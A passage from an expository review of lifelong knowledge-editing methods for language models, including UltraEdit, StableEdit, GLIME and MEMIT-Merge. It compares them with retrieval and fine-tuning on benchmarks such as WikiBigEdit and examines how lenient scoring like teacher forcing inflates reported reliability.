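Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, drop the learned editor and keep the normalization. UltraEdit runs the model forward and backward once on each edit and records k and g at the position of the answer. ROME and MEMIT, by contrast, take the key at the last token of the subject's name and so have to know which words name the subject. After normalizing k and g to k̃ and g̃, UltraEdit sets the desired shift in the layer's output to

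u = −η ‖k̃‖² g̃

The minus sign points the shift toward a lower loss. The learning rate η is only one millionth, but ‖k̃‖² averages about 14,000 for a matrix with 14,336 inputs, so a typical entry of u is around 0.01. With the keys of the batch side by side in K and the shifts in U, UltraEdit then minimizes

‖ΔK − U‖² + ‖Δ‖²

This is ridge regression, a least-squares fit with a penalty on size, and its solution is

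Δ = U Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + I)⁻¹

AlphaEdit's update for a first batch has the same form, except that it includes the projector P and uses the gaps R in place of U. AlphaEdit finds those gaps by searching for a value that produces the new answer, while UltraEdit takes a single step in a promising direction and doesn't check the result. UltraEdit's formula also has no term for old knowledge or earlier edits, and only the running statistics carry over from one batch to the next.

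Gu and colleagues argue that the normalization replaces MEMIT's K₀K₀ᵀ term, because MEMIT's formula simplifies to UltraEdit's if standardizing the keys makes their covariance close to the identity matrix. But the K in UltraEdit's formula holds the original keys, not the normalized ones, and scaling each entry separately doesn't remove the correlations between entries. The normalized key affects the update only through the factor ‖k̃‖². When Ma and colleagues removed that factor from their own version of the method, scores changed by an average of 0.47 points. The benefit must therefore come mainly from normalizing the gradient g, which the comparison with MEMIT doesn't explain.

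### Runs of up to 2 million edits

To test very long sequences of edits, Gu and colleagues built UltraEditBench from Wikidata, a public database of facts. It has about 2 million records, each with a question to edit, a rewording of it and an unrelated question. They made the edits in batches of 100 and tested the model on all of them at the end. The cells again show reliability, generalization and locality.

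| Model | Unedited | 20,000 edits | 2 million edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct | 27.3 / 26.4 / 27.2 | 85.7 / 81.3 / 68.7 | 83.5 / 79.1 / 78.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.8 / 29.9 / 31.1 | 83.7 / 77.3 / 67.3 | 81.7 / 77.3 / 77.1 |
| GPT-J | 22.0 / 21.5 / 22.2 | 84.0 / 76.6 / 64.0 | 81.7 / 76.8 / 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.0 / 25.2 / 26.4 | 79.0 / 71.5 / 64.1 | 80.7 / 75.8 / 76.0 |

UltraEdit's reliability changed by only about 2 points between 20,000 and 2 million edits. Ma and colleagues found that RLEdit also remained stable up to 2 million edits on Mistral and Llama-3, so a trained editor can handle this many edits too. UltraEdit is fast enough to make such runs practical. Ma and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds per edit on Llama-3, or about 39 hours for 2 million edits. UltraEdit can edit a 7-billion-parameter model on a consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory.

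The locality scores in the table, however, measure how often the model answers unrelated questions correctly. A method that left those answers alone would keep LLaMA-3 at about 27%, but its score rose to 78%. The edits changed most of the model's answers to these questions to ones the benchmark counts as correct.

One likely reason is that the model learned what answers in this dataset look like. Many are short database labels such as "community" or "riverine", and a model that has seen thousands of them will guess better on new questions. Some unrelated questions may also overlap with facts that other edits taught. If there is little overlap, the model scores only about 5 points higher on edited questions (83.5%) than on questions that nobody edited, so most of that score is not evidence that it stored 2 million separate facts.

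ZsRE gives stronger evidence of stored facts, though on shorter runs. After 20,000 edits with UltraEdit, LLaMA-3 scored 90.1% on edited questions and 49.5% on unrelated ones, up from 36.8% and 38.9%. After 100,000 edits, the scores were 87.8% and 46.7%. But when Gu and colleagues had another language model grade the written answers, UltraEdit's reliability after 20,000 edits was 52.9%, not 90.1%. AlphaEdit's reliability was slightly higher on that measure, at 58.5%, but its locality was much worse (24.6%, compared with 40.1%).

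Two other tests show limits to UltraEdit's stability. On WikiBigEdit, which draws its edits from real changes to Wikidata, LLaMA-3's reliability fell from 79.6% after 17,000 edits to 69.0% after 500,000. On UnKE, whose edits are long passages of text, Mistral's reliability fell from 92.9% after 500 edits to 62.8% after 1,000, and its locality fell from 65.9% to 38.1%. The other three models showed no such drop on UnKE. Mistral's drop came after only ten batches, so stability over 2 million short-answer edits does not guarantee stability on other kinds of edits.

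### What happens without normalization

When the two teams removed the normalization, the edits had almost no effect, but the models did not break down. Both teams report this as a collapse in performance. Without normalization, UltraEdit's average over three models after 20,000 ZsRE edits was 36.2% for reliability, 35.3% for generalization and 38.1% for locality, compared with 36.1%, 35.3% and 38.1% for the unedited models. In Ma and colleagues' test on Mistral, all five scores were likewise within 0.03 points of the unedited model's.

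The size of the gradients explains why. Ma and colleagues found that the variance of g is about 0.0001 or less in every direction, so dividing by the standard deviation makes its entries at least 100 times larger. Without normalization, a learning rate of one millionth makes the updates too small to matter, and the team measured update sizes falling almost to zero. This test therefore can't separate the benefit of normalizing from the benefit of taking larger steps. A fair test would choose a new learning rate for the raw gradients.

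Freezing the statistics is a more informative test. When Gu and colleagues normalized the features but stopped updating m and s during editing, reliability collapsed to 1.1% and locality to 0.1%, which shows that normalizing by outdated statistics is worse than not normalizing at all. In the worked example, outdated statistics turned 5 and 7 into 2.1 and 3.5, both large and positive. If most entries drift like this, every update pushes the weights in much the same direction.

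Subtracting an up-to-date mean removes that common push. Suppose two edits have the gradients (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0.99, so the two updates would point in nearly the same direction. If the running mean over many edits is (10, 0, 0), subtracting it leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which are at right angles and keep what is specific to each fact.

### Do early edits help later ones?

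Ma and colleagues found that edits made with UltraEdit, RLEdit and MALMEN succeeded more often when other edits had come first, the opposite of what one would expect. They compared making the second half of a sequence of edits after the first half with making it on an untouched model. The full sequence had 20,000 edits for UltraEdit and RLEdit, but only 2,000 for MALMEN.

The team attributes this to the running statistics, which become more accurate as edits accumulate. But earlier edits could also help by teaching the model the form of the answers, as they seem to do on UltraEditBench. To separate the two effects, Ma and colleagues used 100 examples to set the statistics without changing any weights. Scores differed by an average of 0.52 points from those after a warm-up of 2,000 real edits. This result supports their explanation, but the warm-up was much shorter than the 10,000 edits in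 the original experiment. It also suggests that the statistics become good enough very early, so the thousands of edits that follow can improve them less.

### The theorems and their assumptions

Ma and colleagues also offer a proof of why normalization keeps a long sequence stable. They treat the gradients at each step as a sample from a distribution that moves as the weights change, and the running statistics as estimates of its mean and covariance. The proof relies on these assumptions:

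- All edits are independent draws from one fixed distribution of requests.
- A small change in the weights produces only a proportionally small change in the gradients, and the gradients vary to some extent in every direction.
- The mean and covariance of the gradients drift more and more slowly. At step t, the mean moves by at most a constant times 1/t raised to a power slightly above 1, so its total movement stays finite even over an endless sequence. The covariance has a similar limit.
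- Certain averages in the formulas, including the inverse of the estimated covariance, stay finite.

Under these conditions, the error in the running mean shrinks to zero, but the upper bound on the covariance error shrinks only to a constant. The expected squared size of each update stays below a fixed bound. The expected inner product of two updates also approaches zero if the fact-specific parts of their gradients are uncorrelated, so updates for unrelated facts become nearly orthogonal on average.

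Near-orthogonality makes the total change to the weights grow more slowly, but it still grows without limit. If T updates have the same size B and are all at right angles, their sum has size B√T, whereas identical updates would add up to BT. In the run of 2 million edits, T is 20,000, so the total change would be about 141 times the size of a single update instead of 20,000 times. This difference could well be why UltraEdit lasts so long.

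The argument is meant to form a loop in which good estimates keep the updates bounded, bounded updates limit how far the gradients drift, and limited drift makes the next estimates good. The step from updates to drift is the weakest, because the theorem shows only that updates stay below a fixed size, while the drift assumption requires the gradients to move less and less. Updates of constant size could keep the gradients moving at a constant rate, so the slowing drift remains an assumption.

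Ma and colleagues couldn't observe the true drift, so they measured how much the running estimates changed at each step. These changes shrank quickly, but they would have shrunk even if the true mean had kept moving at the same speed. Each update changes the running mean by (n/N)δ, and n/N falls from 1 at the first batch to 1/200 at the two hundredth.

Measurements of the updates themselves are better evidence. On GPT-J, the cosine between consecutive updates stayed close to zero with normalization and moved well away from zero without it. On Llama-3, the size of each update stayed bounded under UltraEdit but grew steadily under AlphaEdit. These results fit the theorem, although they compare only neighboring updates.

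### StableEdit: warm-up and full whitening

Ma and colleagues used the theory to design StableEdit, which changes UltraEdit in two ways. It makes 2,000 warm-up edits before the real ones (20,000 before the longest runs), so that the statistics are already reasonable when the sequence starts. It also replaces the entry-by-entry scaling of the gradient with full whitening:

g̃ = Σ^(−1/2) (g − m)

Σ is the running estimate of the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together. Suppose two entries each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. Entry-by-entry scaling changes nothing, because both variances are already 1. But the gradients have a variance of 1.8 along the direction (1, 1) and only 0.2 along (1, −1). Whitening divides the component along the first direction by √1.8 and the component along the second by √0.2, giving both a variance of 1.

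However, whitening amplifies weak directions, including those the method has estimated badly. For a gradient with 4,096 entries, the paper's formula for Σ is valid only after more than 4,097 examples, about twice as many as the standard warm-up uses. StableEdit sets a minimum for the estimated variances to limit the problem. Ma and colleagues suggest that poor early estimates may be why StableEdit sometimes performs worse than UltraEdit at first and better later.

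The following scores are from their tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with batches of 100. WikiBigEdit had 17,000 edits and the other two datasets 20,000.

| Method | ZsRE | WikiBigEdit | UltraEditBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 36.8 / 35.8 / 38.9 | 24.9 / 35.5 / 38.9 | 27.3 / 26.4 / 27.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 86.1 / 81.2 / 26.3 | 63.2 / 54.7 / 20.2 | 4.5 / 3.2 / 2.8 |
| RLEdit | 91.1 / 89.6 / 41.4 | 75.4 / 70.0 / 37.2 | 83.4 / 78.7 / 63.3 |
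| UltraEdit | 90.1 / 87.4 / 49.5 | 79.6 / 73.5 / 48.5 | 85.7 / 81.3 / 68.7 |
| StableEdit | 90.6 / 88.4 / 48.2 | 81.2 / 76.0 / 45.2 | 88.9 / 85.5 / 69.1 |

The three methods with running normalization do well on all three datasets, while AlphaEdit does well only on ZsRE. MEND and MALMEN also use normalization but mostly fail at this length, so normalization isn't enough by itself. The differences among the top three are small, and RLEdit leads on ZsRE in reliability and generalization. StableEdit's advantage over UltraEdit is somewhat larger on long runs. After 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Llama-3, StableEdit's reliability was 72.4% and UltraEdit's was 69.0%. StableEdit takes 0.10 seconds per edit, and UltraEdit takes 0.07.

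Whitening seems to matter more than the warm-up. On Mistral with WikiBigEdit, StableEdit's reliability fell from 78.9% to 77.0% without the warm-up and to 75.1% without whitening. UltraEdit scored 76.0%, so the warm-up alone gave no visible advantage over it. StableEdit also uses a stronger ridge penalty than UltraEdit and, on Llama-3, changes different weight matrices, so some of its lead could come from those choices.

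### When the kind of edit changes midway

The theory assumes one fixed distribution of edits, but a deployed model might receive corrections about sports for a year and then changes to drug guidelines. The running statistics would adapt slowly because they give every past edit the same weight. If a feature has averaged 4 over 20,000 edits and then averages 10 over the next 400, the running mean moves only to about 4.1. The new edits would get nearly the same normalization as the old ones, even if it didn't suit them. Giving recent edits more weight would be a natural remedy, but neither UltraEdit nor StableEdit does so.

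In one test of such a change, Ma and colleagues warmed up StableEdit on ZsRE, made 20,000 UltraEditBench edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and then switched to 400 ZsRE edits. On those 400 edits, reliability was 89.5%, generalization 84.8% and locality 46.4%, compared with 93.3%, 86.7% and 47.9% without the switch. The loss of about 4 points in reliability is modest, and the model showed no sign of collapse.

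The test was mild, though. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, and the warm-up had already put ZsRE examples into the statistics. The 400 edits also made up only four updates, too few to show whether errors would build up after the switch. Ma and colleagues report that StableEdit still beat UltraEdit, which scored 79.1% on the ZsRE edits, but that figure appears to come from a run without a switch, so it doesn't show how UltraEdit would perform after one.

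Their other tests of mismatched data changed only the warm-up. When they warmed up on medical facts and then edited with ZsRE or FEVER, scores changed by an average of 0.43 points. Thousands of later edits can outweigh 2,000 unsuitable warm-up examples. Adjusting to a change late in a long sequence is harder because the old edits far outnumber the new ones. No one has yet tested a late switch to data as different as the long passages on which UltraEdit failed with Mistral.

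## The case for retrieval or fine-tuning instead of editing

UltraEdit and StableEdit keep working through hundreds of thousands of edits, but editing may still not be the best way to apply so many corrections. An operator could instead leave the model unchanged and store the corrections in a searchable memory, which is called retrieval-augmented generation, or fine-tune the model on them. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) argue that both alternatives beat editing at a realistic scale. Their coauthor Tom Hartvigsen led the work on GRACE, so the group is hardly hostile to model editing.

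They object mainly to how researchers had tested editors. The benchmarks were small, often artificial, and older than the models' training cutoffs, while a real operator has to cover everything that changes between two releases of a model. They conclude that current editors seem unsuitable for long sequences of updates. They recommend retrieval if the operator can accept slower answers, and fine-tuning combined with model merging if not.

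### From Wikidata snapshots to questions

The evidence comes from WikiBigEdit, the benchmark they built for this study. An automated pipeline downloads successive snapshots of Wikidata and compares each one with the last. New or changed facts become edits, and unchanged facts help supply the control questions. The pipeline discards names in non-Roman characters, overly long phrases, and any subject and relation with more than one object, such as a person with two employers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini then write five types of question:

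- **Update** questions ask for the changed fact and measure reliability.
- **Rephrase** questions reword the update question and measure generalization.
- **Persona** questions ask the same thing in the voice of a detective, a pirate, a philosopher, a caveman or a casual speaker.
- **Multi-hop** questions join two changed facts and leave out the link. If the podcast takes its name from the iPod and Apple makes the iPod, the question asks who makes the thing that the podcast is named after.
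- **Locality** questions concern a similar subject and relation with a different answer.

The first version has 506,035 question-answer pairs from eight intervals between February and July 2024, with 26,790 to 121,754 pairs in each. Changes in Wikidata don't always reflect recent events, because contributors also add and correct old facts. For example, one question asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who died in the 12th century.

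### Retrieval and fine-tuning against the editors

Thede and colleagues tested five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral, Gemma and xGen. The editing methods were ROME, its variant R-ROME, MEMIT and WISE.

Their retrieval system leaves the model's weights unchanged. It stores each update question with its answer and an embedding, a vector that represents the question's meaning. For each query, it finds the two stored questions with the closest embeddings and puts them and their answers before the prompt.

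For fine-tuning they used LoRA, which freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. They trained for ten passes over each interval's updates. In the version with merging, they then moved the weights only part of the way to the newly trained ones:

w_merged = 0.75 w_base + 0.25 w_adapted

If training moves a weight from 1.0 to 1.4, merging leaves it at 1.1, and training on the next interval starts from there. This weakens each new update but protects what the model learned before.

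On Llama-2-7b, the performance of the editing methods ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT fell to nearly zero within about 250 updates. WISE, another editing method, kept up with retrieval for fewer than 500 updates and then declined. By 10,000 updates, the model did no better than before editing.

Retrieval and fine-tuning ran through the whole benchmark. The table averages the published scores over the five models, in percent.

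| Method | Update | Rephrase | Persona | Multi-hop | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 45.4 | 43.3 | 37.7 | 40.1 | 45.0 |
| Retrieval | 97.1 | 84.3 | 72.6 | 48.6 | 54.1 |
| LoRA | 52.8 | 47.2 | 39.2 | 36.7 | 37.7 |
| LoRA with merging | 63.3 | 58.3 | 53.2 | 47.4 | 55.7 |

Retrieval's 97.1% is unsurprising because the memory contains the update question itself. The rephrase and persona scores are better evidence. They are far above GRACE's generalization in earlier tests, probably because the retrieval system uses a model trained to compare the meaning of sentences, while GRACE compares raw activations.

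Plain LoRA did well for about the first 100,000 updates, then declined, ending at or below the original model's level. Merging did better after about that point. It caused little forgetting, and training on new updates sometimes improved answers to older ones.

Retrieval was weak on multi-hop questions. These questions don't name the middle entity, so the search has little to match, and it found both facts for only 10% of them. Even with both facts in the prompt, the models rarely combined them.

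The study makes a strong case against the four editors it tested, but all four date from 2024 or earlier, and Thede and colleagues class only WISE as a lifelong method. It did not test AlphaEdit, RLEdit or UltraEdit, so its results can't show whether editing in general is unsuitable.

### Fine-tuning in the usual order

*Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for fine-tuning. Editing papers had long treated fine-tuning as a weak baseline, and Yang and colleagues attribute its poor results to the way those papers ran it. The usual code is what they call depth-first: it trains on one edit until the model has memorized it, then moves to the next and never returns. Ordinary fine-tuning is breadth-first, making several passes over the whole set of edits.

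The toy example from the first section shows why repeating earlier edits helps. Editing Jordan's fact and then Bryant's leaves Jordan's output wrong by 0.4. Repeating both edits cuts the error to 0.08, and a third round cuts it to 0.016. With further rounds, the matrix approaches the joint solution that fits both facts exactly.

Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA3-8B on 1,000 ZsRE facts with a standard fine-tuning method called FT-M. They changed only the training order, from depth-first to breadth-first, and kept one edit per update. Reliability rose from 75.3% to 99.7% and generalization from 67.2% to 91.8%. When they tracked the facts in five groups, depth-first training ended with 51% success on the first group and 96% on the last. After five breadth-first passes, success was at least 97% on every group.

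Grouping edits into small batches reduced the damage to general ability, but batching alone may not be enough. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), larger batches helped MEMIT but hurt FT-M, and no method reached 30% after 1,000 edits in small batches.

The team also looked for the best place to train by testing five choices of weights in each of LLaMA3-8B's 32 layers, 160 locations in all. Almost any of them could store the edits. Training early layers gave better generalization, while training later layers did less harm to general ability. For LLaMA3-8B, they chose the second feed-forward matrix of layer 22. The resulting method, LocFT-BF, is ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or matrix, in small batches over several passes.

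They compared it with the editors on 3,000 WikiBigEdit facts. The cells show reliability and generalization in percent, measured on the model's free-form answers.

| Method | LLaMA3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LocFT-BF | 98.9 / 73.8 | 98.9 / 75.0 | 99.4 / 53.3 |
| UltraEdit | 72.7 / 65.4 | 33.9 / 27.0 | 74.2 / 59.2 |
| RLEdit | 71.1 / 63.3 | 60.8 / 46.5 | 66.4 / 58.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.7 / 51.2 | 3.4 / 3.6 | 4.8 / 3.7 |
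| WISE | 30.3 / 27.0 | 38.0 / 32.5 | 34.4 / 30.6 |
| MEMIT | 10.8 / 10.8 | 12.5 / 10.1 | 31.0 / 25.3 |

LocFT-BF has the highest reliability in every comparison, but UltraEdit and RLEdit both generalize better on Qwen2.5-7B. In its largest run, LocFT-BF put 100,000 ZsRE facts into Qwen2.5-72B, a model about ten times the usual size for such tests, and reached 99.8% reliability and 57.6% generalization.

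The comparison isn't quite equal because LocFT-BF, as described, trains on all the facts together, while the editors are built to receive them in sequence and can't revisit earlier ones. For facts that arrive over time, Yang and colleagues propose adding each one to a growing set and fine-tuning again, either immediately or after collecting a small batch. They consider that this takes little compute, which is true for occasional retraining. At the 0.27 seconds per edit they measured on LLaMA3-8B with ZsRE, training on 100,000 facts takes about 7.5 hours. But retraining on the full set after every 100 new facts would take about 156 days in total if the time per edit stayed the same. UltraEdit, at 0.22 seconds per edit, would take about six hours for the whole sequence. Fine-tuning therefore suits an operator who can save up corrections for days or weeks.

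The comparison also leaves out locality, which is where fine-tuning did worst in the WISE tests.

Results on longer texts give some support to fine-tuning. *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025) tested unstructured text edits on Llama3-8B-Instruct, and its version of fine-tuning outperformed the specialized editors at batch sizes up to 100. Every method got worse as the batches grew.

### The editors' replies

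Gu and colleagues, who designed UltraEdit, object that retrieved text can conflict with what the model learned in training. They cite earlier work for this and don't measure it on WikiBigEdit. The scores from Thede and colleagues suggest that such conflicts were rare there. When the memory contained the exact question, the five models got only 1% to 5% of the answers wrong, from all causes combined. But many WikiBigEdit facts are obscure or recent, so the models may not have learned a firm answer that could conflict with the retrieved text. Famous facts that have just changed would be a harder test.

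Ma and colleagues, who designed StableEdit, say that the delay from retrieval or longer prompts grows roughly in proportion to the number of stored facts, but they give no measurement. On WikiBigEdit, Thede and colleagues found that retrieval only about doubled the time of a forward pass, even with the whole benchmark in memory, because the search is approximate and adds only two entries to the prompt.

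Doubling the time each query takes is still a disadvantage, since an edited model with unchanged architecture adds no time. The relative slowdown should be smaller in ordinary use, though. A question-answer pair in WikiBigEdit averages about 14 tokens, so two of them add about 27, which is a lot for a one-line question but very little for a long document. Retrieving 100 entries instead of one tripled the time but made the right entry easier to find for reworded questions.

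An index also needs upkeep. In the WikiBigEdit results, accuracy on reworded questions from earlier intervals fell as new entries joined the memory and competed with the old ones. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) raises the same concern about a retriever that always adds the four closest edits to the prompt. Thede and colleagues only added entries, so their results don't show what happens when a fact changes twice and the memory holds both answers. The operator would have to delete the old entry or date both. A fine-tuning set that grows in the same way would need the same upkeep.

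The strongest reply is that newer editors do much better on WikiBigEdit than those in the original study. Both teams that designed the newer editors ran 500,000 edits. The table compares the newer editors' scores on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with the scores Thede and colleagues reported on Llama-3-8b, before and after the updates.

| Method | Reliability | Generalization | Persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 46.9 → 99.2 | 44.3 → 86.2 | 40.1 → 74.6 |
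| LoRA with merging | 46.9 → 64.8 | 44.3 → 59.8 | 40.1 → 55.7 |
| UltraEdit | 24.9 → 69.0 | 35.5 → 63.6 | 32.7 → 55.0 |
| StableEdit | 24.9 → 72.4 | 35.5 → 66.9 | 32.7 → 60.4 |

The studies are not directly comparable because their starting scores differ. (The 24.9 may be an error, since the other models in those tests all started slightly higher on the edit questions than on the rewordings.) Thede and colleagues also seem to have averaged the scores taken after each interval, while Gu and colleagues tested all the edits at the end, when the model had had more time to forget.

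Even so, both editors start lower than LoRA with merging but end higher on reliability and generalization. On Mistral, StableEdit reached 74.5% reliability and UltraEdit 71.8%, compared with 61.8% for LoRA with merging. So simple fine-tuning probably no longer beats the best editors at this scale, at least when it is done with LoRA and merging. Retrieval is so far ahead that differences in setup are unlikely to explain the gap.

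Neither design team included retrieval in its main comparisons. Their fine-tuning baseline scored 13.0% on Llama-3 after 17,000 edits, below the unedited model. Yang and colleagues blame results like this on poor implementation. No study has yet compared retrieval, breadth-first fine-tuning and the newest editors on the same WikiBigEdit questions with the same scoring.

On multi-hop questions, retrieval has no clear advantage. After 17,000 edits, UltraEdit raised Llama-3's score by about 9 points (from 26.4% to 35.6%) and Mistral's by about 6 (from 29.9% to 35.8%). Over the whole benchmark, retrieval gained about 5 points on Llama-3 and 10 on Mistral. Gu and colleagues give no multi-hop score for 500,000 edits, so it isn't known whether UltraEdit's gain lasts.

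## Whether high edit scores show that a fact was learned

Many reliability scores in editing papers come from tests that give the model part of the right answer. A single edit often scores close to 100% on such a test, but the edited model may fail when it has to write the whole answer itself, as it would for a user. Requiring the whole answer lowers scores much more for some methods than for others, so it also changes which methods look best.

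### Three scoring shortcuts

Suppose an edit gives a model the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" to the question "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", and each of the three names is one token. When the edited model writes freely, it answers "Wilhelm Wien", who won the prize ten years later.

The usual test has the model predict an answer one token at a time but always feeds it the correct earlier tokens, which is called teacher forcing. For the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", the model correctly predicts "Wilhelm" but then predicts "Wien". The test replaces "Wien" with "Conrad", and the model then easily predicts "Röntgen". The score is the share of tokens predicted correctly, so this wrong answer scores two thirds.

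The test also cuts off the model's output at the length of the correct answer, so errors after that point don't affect the score. *The Mirage of Model Editing* gives examples of outputs that this test would score as fully correct. One edited model gave Röntgen's full name and then kept repeating it. Another was asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, and wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", where the target was "April 1st".

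CounterFact's usual score only compares the probabilities of the new and old answers. Suppose an edit is meant to change the answer from "Albert Einstein" to "Röntgen", and afterward the model gives Einstein a probability of 1%, Röntgen 2% and Marie Curie 60%. The edit counts as a success, but a user would read "Marie Curie".

### Removing the shortcuts one at a time

*The Mirage of Model Editing* introduces QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, to measure the effect of such shortcuts. It tests up to six editing methods on Llama-2-7b-chat, Mistral-7b and Llama-3-8b, using only the questions that each model had answered wrongly. Every edit starts from an unedited copy of the model.

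They then scored the edits in two ways. For the usual score, they gave the model only the question, used teacher forcing, and cut the output at the target's length. For the strict score, they put a short instruction before the question, let the model write until it reached a normal stopping point, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the answer. Average reliability on QAEdit was 95.6% with the usual scoring and 38.9% with the strict scoring. It also fell on ZsRE (from 95.6% to 43.8%) and CounterFact (from 96.5% to 55.7%), so harder questions explain little of the drop. They scored CounterFact by matching tokens, so these figures don't measure the effect of comparing probabilities.

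A smaller test with Llama-3-8b and 3,000 QAEdit questions separates the causes. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above, and the values are reliability percentages. FT-M is fine-tuning, and the ROME column shows a corrected version of that method.

| Scoring | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instruction before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
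| No teacher forcing | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge instead of token matching | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| No cut at the right length | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

For every method except GRACE, the largest drop in score comes from letting the model finish its answer. In these cases, the model often gives the new answer but then keeps generating text. Unedited Llama-3-8b answered nearly half of the QAEdit questions correctly, so it could end an answer properly before editing. Editing probably causes the problem by training the model to produce the target's tokens without training it to stop after them.

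The judge is told to mark a repeated answer as incorrect, even though a user who read Röntgen's name three times would still get the right answer. The strict score can therefore understate what the model stored, just as teacher forcing overstates it.

GRACE fails for a different reason. The added instruction changes the activation that GRACE compares with its stored keys. The paper attributes GRACE's low scores mainly to errors after a correct answer, but that explanation fits WISE much better, because GRACE scored only 0.3% even with the output cut at the right length. The 41.2% that GRACE still scored under teacher forcing is probably close to what an unedited model would get, which shows how lenient the usual scoring is.

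### A thousand edits in a row

The same team then made 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence, one per update. With the strict scoring, FT-M averaged 40.5% over the three models, and the other methods averaged about 3%. On Llama-3-8b, WISE scored 52.6% with the usual scoring and 7.2% with the strict one. ROME and MEMIT collapsed even with the usual scoring.

FT-M badly damaged unrelated answers. Under strict scoring, its locality was 20% on Mistral and below 8% on the two Llama models. WISE also lost its near-perfect locality. On Llama-3-8b, it fell from 100% with ZsRE edits to 10% with QAEdit edits, although the unrelated questions came from ZsRE both times. Those questions resemble Natural Questions, one of QAEdit's sources, so WISE's router may have misclassified them as edits.

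The sequential scores for GRACE are less trustworthy. With the usual scoring, its reliability on Llama-3-8b was 36.8% for sequential edits and 99.9% for single edits. Other teams found at least 93% after 1,000 or more ZsRE edits to similar models. The low score is about what GRACE gets when no entry in its codebook matches, so a setup fault may have kept it from applying the entries.

### GLIME and free generation after thousands of edits

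Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, designed a method, GLIME, to hold up when the model writes freely. It fine-tunes five layers on each edit, using the loss

L = L_edit + L_pref + 0.1 L_replay

L_edit raises the probability of the new answer, and L_replay does the same for a few earlier edits. L_pref trains the model to prefer the better of two responses to ordinary chat requests unrelated to the edits, which is meant to keep the model's writing normal. GLIME also removes the parts of each gradient that lie along directions used by earlier edits.

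Jung and colleagues made each edit as a separate update and scored the final model with teacher forcing and with free generation. For free generation, they put the question in the model's chat format, let the model write up to 16 tokens, and counted a success if the target appeared anywhere in them. This test is more lenient than the judge in the QAEdit tests, and WISE's output "Canada Canada Canada" would pass it. The cells show reliability in percent, first with teacher forcing and then with free generation.

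| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, MQuAKE | Llama-3.1-8B, ZsRE | Qwen2.5-7B, MQuAKE | Qwen2.5-7B, ZsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLIME | 93.7 → 83.0 | 91.5 → 67.0 | 95.8 → 77.2 | 94.8 → 41.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 91.2 → 60.4 | 88.2 → 53.8 | 98.6 → 20.1 | 98.4 → 35.4 |
| WISE | 47.9 → 19.3 | 37.9 → 7.3 | 51.2 → 27.4 | 46.3 → 23.1 |
| GRACE | 31.0 → 3.5 | 37.8 → 2.1 | 34.9 → 5.0 | 41.4 → 2.4 |

Teacher forcing can't account for all of AlphaEdit's drop on Qwen2.5-7B, the most striking of the drops. A one-token answer such as "Canada" has no earlier answer tokens to supply, so any drop in its score must come from the change of prompt. MQuAKE's edit prompts are unfinished sentences, such as "jazz was created in the country of", which suit a chat format poorly. Its rewordings are questions, and AlphaEdit scored higher on them (38.9%) than on the prompts used for the edits (20.1%).

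One of the MQuAKE edits changed Frank R. Strayer's country of citizenship to Canada. After 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit, the Llama model replied that it had no information on him when prompted in the chat format.

GLIME's lead on Llama-3.1-8B doesn't seem to depend on lenient matching, since its reliability was still 77.5% when GPT-4o judged the MQuAKE answers. Another result suggests that writing the right answer isn't enough to show that a model learned the fact. Without L_pref, GLIME's reliability was almost unchanged at 82.6%, but its accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions about the edited facts fell from 63.3% to 1.4%. However, the model may have lost the ability to handle multiple-choice questions.

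The longest run had 5,000 ZsRE edits and compared only GLIME and AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit's performance dropped sharply after about 3,000 edits, while GLIME's declined more slowly. GLIME's designers ran these tests themselves, and GLIME's lead on ZsRE with Qwen2.5-7B was only about 6 points.

### Several facts about one subject

A real update may change several facts about one subject, such as a company's CEO and its headquarters. Such updates are hard for MEMIT and AlphaEdit because edits to one subject have nearly the same key but need different values. A variant called MEMIT-Merge finds a single value that produces all the new facts about the subject.

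Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, tested edited models on 2,000 questions that came with an instruction, such as to answer in a few words. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT-Merge scored 99.2% with the wording used for the edit and 75.5% with the instructions. With the instructions, AlphaEdit scored 63.8%, MEMIT 50.5% and the unedited model 26.0%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit scored 34.3% and MEMIT 35.9%, not far above the unedited model's 22.4%.

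Liu and colleagues explain the failures by comparing two distances. If k is the key from the edit's own wording, k′ the key from the instruction prompt and Δ the weight change, the instruction moves the edit's effect on the layer's output by

D = ‖Δ(k′ − k)‖

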